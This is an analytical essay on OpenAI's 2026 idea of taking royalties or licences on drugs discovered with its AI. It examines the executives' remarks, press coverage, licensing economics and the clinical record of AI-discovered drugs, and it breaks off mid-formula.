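# OpenAI's proposal to take royalties on drugs discovered with its AI

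## What Altman and Friar said about drug royalties

In early 2026 OpenAI suggested that it might supply its AI to drug makers in return for a share of what the resulting drugs earn. In one version it would also cover the cost of running the AI, much as an investor would. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea, he said the company had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

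At the start of February, the proposal consisted of four short remarks made over a little more than two weeks. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made three of them and Altman made the other. Neither named a percentage, a partner or a starting date. The remarks describe three different deals, and who loses money when a drug fails, as most do, depends on the deal.

### From target to approval, and who gets paid when

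A drug project usually begins with a target, which is a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. They look for a compound that acts on the target, adjust it until it works well enough, and test it in cells and animals. A compound that passes these tests becomes a drug candidate and moves on to three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for first signs that the drug works, and phase 3 has to prove that it does, usually in a much larger group of patients. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether the company may sell the drug. The whole process often takes more than ten years.

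In October 2026, Altman said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years. He added that testing and an FDA review would still have to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), an announcement of research grants from the OpenAI Foundation, puts the failure rate of drug candidates in clinical trials at 90%.

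A company that helps with the discovery can be paid at several points along this path. An upfront payment is due at signing, whatever happens later. A milestone payment is a fixed sum due only when the drug reaches an agreed stage, such as the start of a phase 1 trial. A royalty is a percentage of the drug's sales, so it comes last, and only if the drug wins approval and people buy it. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would bring in $20 million a year in royalties.

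AI companies mostly use usage-based pricing rather than royalties. Customers pay for the amount of AI they consume, measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text or data. They are in effect renting compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that AI models run on. The two main uses of compute are training and inference. In a Washington talk, transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education, and inference to answering a physics question afterwards. A drug maker that uses OpenAI's models to work on a target is buying inference.

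Metered pricing charges customers for usage even if the work leads nowhere, while outcome-based pricing charges them only when an agreed result is achieved, such as the AI resolving a support request without human help. A royalty also depends on success, but the payment grows with the size of that success. "Value sharing", a phrase Friar used at Davos, covers any arrangement in which the supplier's pay rises with what the customer earns from the product.

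### Friar's post of 18 January

The first of the four remarks is the only one in writing. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website, Friar (2026) wrote that the company's consumer and workplace subscriptions, usage-based pricing, advertising and commerce all follow one principle, that its business model should scale with the value its AI delivers. She then described what might follow as AI moves into scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modelling: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created."

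IP is intellectual property, which for a drug mainly means patents. The sentence doesn't mention royalties, and drug discovery is only one of four fields Friar had in mind. The wording is also broad. "Licensing" could mean that OpenAI licenses its models to a customer or that the customer licenses a discovery to OpenAI. Outcome-based pricing could mean just a fixed bonus when a project meets its goal. The only firm word is "will", and both Friar and Altman used softer verbs when they later spoke about the subject.

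Friar wrote in the post that developers and businesses who build on OpenAI's models through its API (the interface that lets their software call the models directly) spend "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". Strictly speaking, they spend in proportion to tokens. A laboratory pays the same for a thousand searches whether they find nothing or a drug worth billions. Customers who get nothing will presumably stop buying over time, so usage does roughly follow value. But the match is poor in drug discovery, where a few results account for nearly all the value, and a share of sales would tie OpenAI's payment more closely to those results.

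### A share of sales: the podcast of 19 January

The next day OpenAI released an episode of its own podcast with Friar and the investor Vinod Khosla as guests. The host asked how the company decides how much compute it needs. Friar discussed data centres, then products, then business models. After credits, commerce and ads, she raised an idea she liked for the "longer term", asking "would we do licensing models". She gave the example of a customer that licenses OpenAI's technology, has a breakthrough and sees the drug take off. Then, she said, "we get a license portion of all its sales." She called this "great alignment for us with our customer". The quotations come from StationLM's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), a machine transcript that spells her name "Fryer", so they may contain small errors.

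Under this arrangement, OpenAI licenses its technology to the drug maker, which owns whatever it finds and pays OpenAI a percentage of the drug's sales as the fee. This is in substance a royalty, although Friar did not use the word.

Friar did not say who would pay for the compute. If the share of sales replaced the usual charges, OpenAI would run the models at its own expense and get nothing back from a project that failed. If the share came on top of the usual charges, the customer would still pay for the compute, and OpenAI would risk only the extra income it hoped for. The drug maker pays for laboratory work and trials in both cases. Her remark about alignment fits the first reading better. A supplier paid by usage earns more from a long search, successful or not, while a supplier paid from sales needs the search to produce a drug that people buy. With both kinds of income, OpenAI would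 have some of each motive.

StationLM also quotes Friar as saying that the many business models give her options that "allow me to keep paying for the compute." Drug licensing came up as one more way to fund data centres, though a distant one.

### Rights in the drug: Davos, 21 January

Two days later Friar sat on a panel about AI infrastructure at the World Economic Forum in Davos, moderated by Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information. Friar gave much the same account of OpenAI's growing list of business models as on the podcast, including the comparison with a Rubik's cube, and again mentioned drug discovery last. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), she said that OpenAI could "ultimately" do "some real value sharing". As an example, she raised the possibility of OpenAI taking a licence "down the line to the drug that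 is discovered", which would serve "as a way to pay for it".

In the arrangement described at Davos, OpenAI would receive a licence to the drug, rather than grant a licence to its technology as described on the podcast.

A licence to a drug is permission from the patent's owner to make, use or sell it. OpenAI does not make or sell medicines, so it would have to pass the permission on to a company that does and collect payment from it, or sell the rights outright. If a drug maker changes strategy and shelves a promising compound, a partner owed a percentage of sales receives nothing, while a partner with a licence might be able to take the compound to another manufacturer, depending on how broad the licence is. A licence can also give its holder a say over where the drug is sold and who produces it, which a share of the revenue does not.

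"Pay for it" most naturally means paying for the AI. On that reading, the customer gives OpenAI rights instead of money. OpenAI pays for the compute during the search, and if the search produces no drug, OpenAI's licence is worthless. The drug maker again loses whatever it spent on laboratories and trials.

Friar probably did not mean to propose something new in the space of two days. She was speaking off the cuff both times, and the licence to the drug may have been shorthand for the share of sales she had described on the podcast. But a contract would have to specify which of the two OpenAI would get, and the customer would give up far more by granting rights in the drug.

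Later in the same panel, she described a similar deal in which OpenAI had agreed to buy chips from AMD and received warrants in exchange, which are rights to buy shares on set terms. According to dig.watch, she said OpenAI could end up owning almost 11% of AMD if it bought all the chips. She called this "a great alignment of incentives", nearly the phrase she had used about drugs. But with AMD, OpenAI is the customer and takes a stake in its supplier because its orders make the supplier more valuable, whereas in drug discovery it would be the supplier taking a stake in its customer's success.

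The drug remark drew little notice that day. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) led with advertising.

### Compute as an investment: Altman at Cisco, 3 February

Altman talked about drug royalties in an interview with Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, at Cisco's AI conference in San Francisco, after the conversation turned to how OpenAI makes money. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026), a summary of the 24-minute interview, puts partnerships in scientific discovery last on his list, after subscriptions, the coding tool Codex, a cloud service for businesses, and advertising. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026) also covers his answer on business models, quoting him on the cloud service but omitting the royalty.

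The fullest quotation is in Briefly's *OpenAI CEO outlines AI revenue opportunities*, an extract from the trade publication Mobile World Live. Altman imagined OpenAI spending billions of dollars on inference to cure diseases. He said it might explore partnerships in which "we pay for that cost in partnership with the drug company" and OpenAI would receive "some royalty" in return. "This is not something we're doing now", he said, but he expected research at the frontier of science to cost a great deal, and so "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor in some of those cases."

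Altman says here that OpenAI would pay for some or all of the compute; the other three remarks don't specify who would pay. OpenAI would contribute AI work where an ordinary investor would contribute money, and it would receive a royalty in return. Altman used the word "royalty" before Friar did, and he did not ask for rights in the drug.

The risk is easier to see here than in Friar's versions. "That cost" refers to inference, so if the drug failed, OpenAI would lose what it had spent on inference, and the drug maker would lose what it had spent on everything else, including trials. OpenAI doesn't take that risk when it sells tokens. Suppose OpenAI spent $1 billion on inference for a single candidate, which is the scale Altman used, and the candidate had the one-in-ten chance of getting through trials that the OpenAI Foundation's figure implies. Royalties from a success would then have to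 total $10 billion for OpenAI to break even on average. That calculation leaves out the years of waiting and any searches that never produce a candidate. However, AI might improve the odds, and one large run might yield several candidates.

It also explains why Altman limited the idea to "some of those cases". Ordinary inference has become cheap. At Davos, Friar said the cost of a million tokens had dropped from about $33 with GPT-4 to nine cents with GPT-5 mini, according to dig.watch. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the trend. A drug maker buying at near that price does not need an investor to help pay. Altman had larger-scale work in mind. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* paraphrased him as saying that the investor's role would apply where customers could not cover the cost alone. He said customers who simply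 use the models through the API would owe nothing extra, according to GMT8 Press' *OpenAI digs into the pharmaceutical new battlefield*.

At the Washington infrastructure summit, some weeks after the Cisco interview, Altman again discussed runs of that size, saying that a model might "someday" spend billions of dollars on one valuable problem, according to Rev's transcript. But he described OpenAI's business there as selling tokens, which people would buy "on a meter" and use for whatever they liked. OpenAI could do both, selling metered tokens to nearly everyone and investing in a few enormous projects. Still, his description suggests that the royalty was a side thought to the main plan of selling tokens.

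OpenAI's loss when a candidate fails in phase 2 depends on the arrangement. If it takes a share of sales on top of normal charges, it keeps its token revenue and misses only the extra income. If it takes a licence in place of payment, it is not paid for its work and holds rights to a compound that nobody wants. With Altman's investment, it loses all or part of the inference bill, which is large by design because its size was the reason for the deal.

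### How the press retold it

Several phrases now used for the proposal come from journalists. After Davos, The Information ran the headline "OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries". Friar had asked a "what if" question and had put the licence "down the line", a phrase the site left out of its quotation. The headline had some basis, since her post three days earlier did say "will", but the proposal lacked the terms a plan usually has.

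The Information also described Friar's remark as referring to a "profit-sharing stake", and PYMNTS repeated a similar description. But neither Friar nor Altman mentioned profits in these remarks. Friar said "sales" on the podcast, and Altman said "royalty", which normally means a share of sales. If a drug brings in $1 billion in sales in a year but costs its maker $1.1 billion to produce, promote and keep on the market, a partner would still be paid a royalty but would get nothing from a share of profits.

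News reports made Altman's remarks sound firmer too. Bloomberg Law wrote cautiously that OpenAI "may consider" investing in or subsidising firms that make heavy use of its AI, and "possibly" taking a royalty. Even this goes slightly beyond what he said. Investing in a firm suggests buying shares in it, whereas Altman spoke of paying for the inference and being an investor in certain "cases", which sounds more like backing individual projects. The Ukrainian news agency UNN then changed "may consider" to "plans" in its headline, *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties*, although the article's first sentence still said the company was "considering" it.

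*Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (Albergotti, 2026), a column published on the news site Semafor the day after the Cisco interview, described the idea as "Give away OpenAI's software for free" to biotech companies in exchange for royalties on their drugs, and predicted that they would refuse. "Free" is Albergotti's word. It fits one reading of Friar's question at Davos, in which the licence replaces payment, but it fits Altman's remarks less well. He spoke of paying "in partnership with the drug company", which leaves room for the company to cover part of the bill. He was also talking about a few projects too expensive for a customer to fund alone, whereas Albergotti describes an offer to biotech companies in general.

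## OpenAI's case for taking a share of results

Friar argued that OpenAI should earn more when its AI delivers more for the customer. Altman argued for taking a share because he expected scientific discovery with AI to "require so much capital", as PYMNTS quoted him, that some customers could not fund it alone.

The two halves fit together well. Picture a small company with a promising target and little money. OpenAI has the computers. If OpenAI runs the search and takes a percentage of the drug's sales, a search goes ahead that otherwise wouldn't, the company pays only once it has something to sell, and OpenAI earns far more from a success than it would have charged for the tokens. That argument needs four claims to hold:

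1. A successful discovery is worth far more than the tokens that went into it.
2. Some customers cannot pay for the compute themselves.
3. A share of sales gives OpenAI and its customer the same interest.
4. OpenAI can spread its bets over many projects, so that it survives the failures.

### What a discovery is worth, and what OpenAI can charge

A good drug is worth more than the tokens used to discover it. If $10 million of compute leads to a medicine that sells $1 billion a year, the sales would far exceed the cost of compute even if nine in ten such searches fail, since ten searches would cost $100 million.

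But suppliers can rarely charge what their product is worth to the buyer, because the buyer will go elsewhere if the price is too high. On OpenAI's podcast, Friar said she thinks of AI as "much more like infrastructure, like electricity", according to StationLM. Power companies don't collect royalties on drugs, even though laboratories need electricity to discover them.

OpenAI already faces this pressure at the cheap end of its range. In September 2026, Friar said usage of OpenAI's Luna model had risen roughly tenfold after the company cut its price by 80% (Hu, 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*, Reuters). Ten times the usage at a fifth of the price brings in about twice the revenue, so the cut seems to have paid off. But Friar defended the new price by comparing it with the cost of running GLM 5.3, a Chinese rival, rather than with what users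 earn from Luna.

OpenAI could fairly reply that curing a disease will require more than its budget model. If its best system can find drugs that no rival's can, a customer has no alternative, and OpenAI can ask for a good part of the value. Its claim to a share therefore depends on its lead over other AI companies in that particular search when the two sides negotiate. If a competitor offers the same search for cash instead of royalties, the size of the drug market doesn't help OpenAI.

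Charging for results also requires both sides to agree on what the result was and who produced it. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public pricing of 52 products from leading AI companies and found only one with outcome-based pricing, from the customer-service company Sierra, though 23 of the products had no public prices. Three more examples in a separate, hand-picked group were also in customer service, where it is easy to see whether the software resolved a complaint. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, who co-founded Sierra, expects companies to focus more on outcome-based pricing within 12 months, according to *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (Chang, 2026). Drug sales are easy to count, but the AI's contribution to them is hard to measure alongside that of the chemists and the people who ran the trials. A contract can avoid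 this problem by listing the compounds or the target it covers, regardless of who deserves the credit.

### Who is short of money

A large drug company that can pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a phase 3 trial does not need OpenAI's help to pay $10 million for compute. *Milestone Payments or Royalties?* (Crama, De Reyck and Degraeve, 2008) describes the usual division of labour, in which small biotechnology companies often lack the money to develop a drug fully and large companies have both the money and the sales force.

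So Altman's claim about capital fits small biotechs better. *The Health of Nations Fund*, a proposal for a large drug-investment fund, notes that early research has such trouble attracting investors that people in the industry call it the "Valley of Death". *The Role of Equity, Royalty, and Fixed Fees in Technology Licensing* (Savva and Taneri, 2014) calls companies founded on university research "cash starved". Even those with venture capital try to make it last, and would much rather pay a supplier later than now.

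This claim is in some tension with the one about value. If compute costs $10 million, a successful drug is worth many times that, but a biotech with a good target has a fair chance of raising the money from ordinary investors. Almost nobody could pay $1 billion for compute, but at that price OpenAI would need $10 billion from each success. The proposal looks best for a search costing perhaps tens of millions of dollars, at a company with good science but poor access to capital.

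OpenAI is also an odd choice of financier. It loses money, so it has to raise what it invests, probably on worse terms than a profitable drug maker could get. It is not in a position to be especially patient either. In December 2026 it was reportedly telling staff to focus on short-term revenue before its stock market listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). Royalties on a drug that OpenAI starts looking for today might begin in the late 2030s.

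OpenAI can invest in kind. If a search with a list price of $10 million costs OpenAI $6 million to run, it has only $6 million at stake, whereas an outside investor would have to put up the full $10 million. This advantage disappears when compute is scarce, because OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to someone else at full price. In January, Friar said on the podcast that the company felt "absolutely constrained on compute". But she acknowledged in her post that capacity sometimes exceeds demand, and a drug search would be a sensible use for machines that would otherwise stand idle.

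### Whose interests a royalty aligns

Some evidence supports Friar's point about alignment, at least as a criticism of metered pricing. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) compares what customers pay for an AI model's hidden reasoning with what that reasoning costs to run. In all the configurations it measured, across three deployments, raising the reasoning budget increased the metered bill faster than the cost. A supplier that charges by usage therefore gains from longer reasoning, whether or not it helps the customer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, suspect that today's AI pricing is an early habit that became the norm without being the best arrangement.

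With a royalty, OpenAI would want to use its best model, assign good people to the project and drop a hopeless search early. Economists have studied a similar problem in university licensing, where a company buys the rights to an invention but still needs the inventor's help to make it work. An inventor who has already received a flat fee has little reason to keep helping, so some of the payment has to depend on success.

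A payment tied to results can be a milestone payment instead of a royalty. In *Inventor Moral Hazard in University Licensing*, Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby (2008) model university licences and find that a milestone payment motivates the inventor as well as a royalty does and causes less damage. In their model, a royalty makes sense only if the company buying the licence is averse to risk. They also surveyed 112 businesses that license university inventions. The businesses considered milestones the most important payment for securing the inventor's cooperation, and did not appear to use royalties for that purpose.

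A royalty does harm because it acts as an extra cost on every packet sold, so the drug maker will tend to charge a little more and sell a little less. When both sides know the same things about the product, Savva and Taneri rank fixed fees above shares in the company, and shares above royalties. A fixed fee leaves the developer with the whole reward for any further effort. Shares take away part of that reward, and royalties do the same while also distorting sales. Stanford University took both shares and royalties when it licensed Google's original search technology. By 2005 it had sold the shares for $336 million, while the royalties in 2011 came to about $400,000. Google is not a typical case, but OpenAI could also ask a small biotech for shares. Shares in a large drug company would be a poor substitute for royalties, since one drug has little effect on the share price.

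A royalty can do more harm before the drug reaches the market. Suppose a phase 3 trial costs $300 million and has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the drug will bring in $2 billion over its life, of which $640 million is profit before the cost of the trial. The average payoff is $320 million, so the developer goes ahead. Now add a 3% royalty. It takes $60 million of the profit, the average payoff falls to $290 million, and the developer stops. Dechenaux and colleagues write the general condition as

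z(1 − t)π ≥ C

where z is the chance of success, π the profit, t the share of profit that goes to someone else, and C the cost still to come. Here t can be no higher than 6.25%, which corresponds to a royalty of just 2% of sales.

A 3% royalty would lead a developer to abandon a trial only if the drug were borderline. A developer expecting $5 billion in profit would finish the trial either way. OpenAI could agree to lower its rate to rescue a borderline drug, since it would earn nothing if the drug were abandoned, but it would have to trust the developer's figures.

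OpenAI would also depend on decisions it has no part in. Crama and colleagues recall that after Pfizer withdrew the inhaled insulin Exubera, the biotech company Nektar accused Pfizer of marketing it badly. A customer may even shelve a drug. Thursby, Thursby and Dechenaux (2004), in *Shirking, Sharing Risk and Shelving*, suggest annual payments as a remedy, because they make it expensive to keep an unused licence.

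Royalties have an advantage over early milestones because they depend on whether the drug works. A milestone due at the start of phase 1 would pay OpenAI for a compound that looks good enough to test. A milestone plus a small royalty would probably provide most of the alignment Friar wants at a lower cost to the drug maker, but it would give OpenAI much less of the upside.

### Spreading the bets

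Pooling drug projects to make the risk bearable is a well-established idea. *The Health of Nations Fund* builds on it, and *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes earlier proposals for a "megafund" that would hold stakes in many drugs. It adds that the investment company Royalty Pharma already transfers risk in a similar way.

Royalties could be profitable for OpenAI, and spreading its spending over many projects would make a loss less likely. Suppose it spends $10 million on compute for each project, each project has a 10% chance of success, and each success brings in royalties worth $200 million. With one project, OpenAI has a 90% chance of losing the full $10 million. With 50 projects, it spends $500 million and receives $1 billion on average. If the projects succeed or fail independently, its chance of losing money overall is only about 11%.

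Successes and failures might not even out across OpenAI's projects. If its model has a consistent weakness, such as missing a certain kind of toxicity, it will make the same mistake in project after project. Altman was also talking about only a few enormous searches. Even ten independent projects with a 10% chance of success each would have a 35% chance of all failing.

Pooling also doesn't raise the average return. If each project loses money on average, pooling 50 of them only makes a loss more certain. So it matters a great deal which companies would sign up.

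### Which companies would take the deal

Suppose two firms each need $10 million of compute, and OpenAI lets them either pay cash or hand over a royalty that will be worth $200 million if the drug succeeds. One firm knows its project has a 10% chance of success. The royalty would cost it $20 million on average, so it pays cash. The other firm knows its project has a 1% chance. The royalty would cost it only $2 million on average, so it chooses the royalty. OpenAI spends $10 million on the weaker firm's search and gets back $2 million on average, so it loses an average of $8 million.

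This is adverse selection, because the customers know more about their projects than OpenAI does, and the ones who accept its offer are the ones it should have avoided. The royalty and the cash price cost a firm the same at a 5% chance of success, where the royalty averages $10 million. Below that, the royalty is cheaper for the firm, and OpenAI loses money. If all the firms have cash, know their odds and pick the cheaper option, every royalty deal OpenAI signs will be a bad one. Asking for a larger royalty makes the problem worse. With a royalty worth $400 million, the threshold drops to 2.5%, so a firm with a 4% chance, which would have taken the original deal, now pays cash as well.

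A similar problem keeps American students from financing college by selling a share of their future earnings, according to *Opportunity Unraveled* (Herbst and Hendren, 2024). Students know a lot about their own prospects that financiers can't see. To cover losses on those who would sign up because they expect to earn little, financiers would have to charge the typical student $1.64 in present value for every dollar provided. Students won't accept those terms, so the private market collapses.

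If the strong firm has no cash, however, both firms take the royalty deal. OpenAI spends $20 million and expects $22 million back, a profit of $1 million per deal. To break even, it needs at least four strong firms for every five weak ones. The claim that some customers can't pay therefore matters for the quality of OpenAI's projects as well as the number of its customers, because without strong firms that are short of cash, its pool fills up with bad projects. Those strong firms must also lack a better offer. If a venture capitalist would fund the search for a stake worth $15 million on average, the strong firm will take that deal instead.

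Royalties could attract strong firms for two other reasons. First, a small company might reasonably prefer giving up $20 million on average, and only after a success, to risking $10 million that it needs to stay in business. Second, OpenAI may be a better judge of its AI model than its customers are. In an economic model by Gallini and Wright, which Crama and colleagues summarise, owners of good inventions accept part of their pay in royalties, while owners of bad ones insist on a fixed fee. A drug maker that has heard too many promises about AI might take OpenAI's willingness to wait for its money as a sign of confidence.

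Drug licensing also seems to work better in practice than in the example. *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Liberatore and Riccaboni, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 27% of the drugs large companies licensed from others succeeded in the clinic, against 16% of those they had originated themselves. If sellers were mainly getting rid of their failures, the licensed drugs should have done worse, so buyers evidently can screen projects. But buyers have their own scientists examine an existing compound and its data, while OpenAI would have to commit compute before a compound existed. The paper's own results suggest that the market prices incremental drugs well but novel ones, the kind Altman had in mind, less well.

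Even rough screening would be worth paying for. For example, if OpenAI funded eight firms without cash, four strong and four weak, it would make $8 million on average. If it spent $1 million examining each firm and turned away three of the weak ones, it would make $24 million. But if the strong firms had cash and stayed away, screening would only reduce OpenAI's losses.

A co-payment, meaning cash charged alongside the royalty, deters firms that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a success is worth $400 million to a firm before OpenAI's share, ignoring other development costs, and that a weak firm has a 1% chance of success and a strong firm has a 10% chance. The search is worth $4 million on average to the weak firm, so it would not pay $10 million in cash for it, but it would accept a $200 million royalty, which costs it $2 million on average. If OpenAI instead asks for $3 million in cash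 and a $140 million royalty, the weak firm's average cost rises to $4.4 million and it declines. The strong firm pays $17 million on average for a search worth $40 million to it, and needs only $3 million upfront. The money that drug makers have to spend on laboratory work already deters some weak firms.

OpenAI could also offer firms a choice of several combinations of cash and royalty. Crama and colleagues find that royalties should be lower for customers who rate a project more highly. Savva and Taneri reach a similar result for companies spun out of universities.

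A buy-out clause would let the drug maker cancel the royalty for a fixed price. *Turning the Tables in R&D Licensing Contracts* (Taneri and Crama, 2020) describes a 2018 agreement between Biohaven, a drug company, and Royalty Pharma that included a $155 million buy-back option. Suppose OpenAI's customers could cancel the $200 million royalty for $40 million after phase 2. The strong firm has a one-in-four chance of getting that far and a 40% chance of success from there. By then the royalty would cost it $80 million on average, so it pays the $40 million instead, which is much easier to raise after good trial results. The clause lowers the firm's average cost at the outset from $20 million to $10 million, the same as paying cash, so it no longer has a reason to avoid the deal.

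The clause also appeals to the weak firm. If the firm's chance of getting through phase 2 is one in 40, its average cost falls from $2 million to $1 million, and OpenAI's loss on it grows to $9 million. OpenAI would also need a co-payment or good screening, and it would collect $40 million on its best projects instead of the $200 million it had hoped for.

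## The case that drug makers would refuse

Screening, co-payments and buy-out clauses matter only if good drug makers are interested in the deal. Albergotti predicted that they would refuse it. He accepts that AI can generate plenty of drug candidates, which generally do better than others in phase 1, but says they are no more likely to win FDA approval because trials, rather than discovery, limit medical progress. He adds that the models are still very inaccurate because the biological training data are sparse and incomplete, and that using AI to run the trials would bring only "marginal gains".

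A drug maker would therefore give up part of its revenue for something that does little to get a drug approved. Albergotti compares this to offering the novelist Stephen King free Microsoft Word in exchange for a percentage of his next book.

The comparison also raises the problem of competition, which limits what OpenAI can charge however useful its AI is.

### Eroom's law and the bottleneck

Albergotti supports his claim about trials with Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. That is a roughly hundredfold fall over the period. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, because the trend is the opposite of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

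Albergotti describes the law as trials getting more expensive while success rates drop. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) describes it as research slowing down because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. Both could explain the trend, but it combines all research spending, so it can't show whether discovery or trials are responsible.

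*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases of clinical trials take 10.8 years on average for a cancer drug and cost $671 million, including the cost of capital and of failed programmes. Fewer than 5% of these drugs get through all three phases.

Drugs often fail in trials because of mistakes made years earlier. If a compound doesn't work because its target has little to do with the disease, a faster trial only reveals the problem sooner. Suppose a company has to run ten programmes at $300 million each to get one approval, for a total of $3 billion. Making every programme 20% cheaper saves $600 million. Doubling the success rate means the company needs only five programmes, which saves $1.5 billion. Better discovery could therefore cut trial costs more than improving the trials themselves would, as long as AI does pick drugs that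 are more likely to work.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The usually quoted phase 1 success rate for AI-discovered drugs comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, only some of which had results. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, which summarises the study, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in phase 1 (about 87%) and 4 of 10 in phase 2 (40%). *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical rates of 40–65% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2.

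"AI-discovered" here includes small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines that AI found, existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease, and compounds aimed at a target that AI suggested. A repurposed drug may already have a safety record in people, so its success in phase 1 is weak evidence that AI designs safe molecules. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the label inconsistently and that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

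Ten drugs is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 4 successes out of 10 runs from about 17% to 69%, so the true phase 2 success rate could be much worse or much better than the historical one. For phase 1 the interval is about 69% to 96%, which is above the whole historical range. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the higher phase 1 rate, but the choice of projects might. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

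The study gives no approval rate, so it doesn't support Albergotti's claim that these drugs are no more likely to be approved. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that they are more likely to be. AZoLifeSciences' *Improving Drug Discovery With AI* points out that a higher phase 1 success rate with an unchanged phase 2 rate could nearly double the overall success rate. At a historical phase 1 rate of 50%, 20 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through phase 2, compared with 35 at the AI rate. If both groups then do equally well in phase 3 and FDA review, AI-discovered drugs are 75% more likely to be approved.

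A higher success rate would help anyone holding a royalty. If a candidate's overall chance of success rose from 10% to 17.5%, OpenAI would need $5.7 billion from each successful drug, instead of $10 billion, to recover inference costs of $1 billion per candidate.

However, the improvement saves drug makers less than it seems to. At the historical rates, a company needs on average five phase 1 trials and 2.5 phase 2 trials to get one drug through phase 2. At the AI rates, it needs about three phase 1 trials but still 2.5 phase 2 trials. It therefore saves money on the early safety trials but not on the larger ones that follow. Albergotti draws the wrong conclusion about approval from these numbers, but he has a good point that the expensive failures happen in the later trials.

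*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why AI might help in phase 1 but not in phase 2. Phase 1 results depend mostly on the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and gets rid of it, while phase 2 results depend on whether acting on the target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at making molecules with the right properties but no better at choosing targets. This also fits Albergotti's point about sparse data, since chemists have measured the properties of many molecules, while much less is known about what causes most diseases.

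### Results since the 2024 study

Rentosertib is a better test of AI's ability in biology, because AI helped find the drug's target as well as design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and the benefit increased with the dose. These results are encouraging, but the trial was far too small to establish whether the drug works.

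Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is much further along. In June 2026 it beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a head-to-head phase 3 trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The difference was statistically significant (Chu, *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). The FDA has begun its review and should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

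Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger, a software company whose tools combine physics simulations with machine learning. The drug blocks the same enzyme as Sotyktu, TYK2. Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis, so the head-to-head trial mainly tested which company had the better molecule. Computers seem to be good at finding better molecules for a known target. Takeda paid $4 billion for zasocitinib, so such a molecule can be very valuable even if AI never solves the harder biology.

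*AI in Drug Discovery* describes setbacks in other programmes at three well-known AI companies. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its compound REC-994, Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach didn't work well, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* takes a less favourable view of the overall record than Jayatunga and colleagues did. It finds that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as others, but says it is too early for firm conclusions.

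Scientific Computing World quotes the computational scientist Peter Coveney as saying that no AI drug has reached the market. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, people will argue about whether it is the first.

### Could a drug maker use something else?

An AI system that proposes a drug molecule is more like a novel's co-author than like Microsoft Word, which has no influence on whether the novel sells. Co-authors get royalties. Companies that design drugs with their own AI also negotiate royalties, although they usually contribute laboratory work or compounds as well.

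King can also afford Word, so getting it free is worth almost nothing to him. But Altman was talking about inference bills that customers could not pay alone. If OpenAI helped pay those bills, it would be acting more like a publisher, which pays the author an advance and keeps much of the income if the book succeeds.

Word does resemble OpenAI's models in having competitors. A drug maker will compare OpenAI's offer with the best alternative, and the most it should be willing to pay on average is

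c + (p₁ − p₀)V

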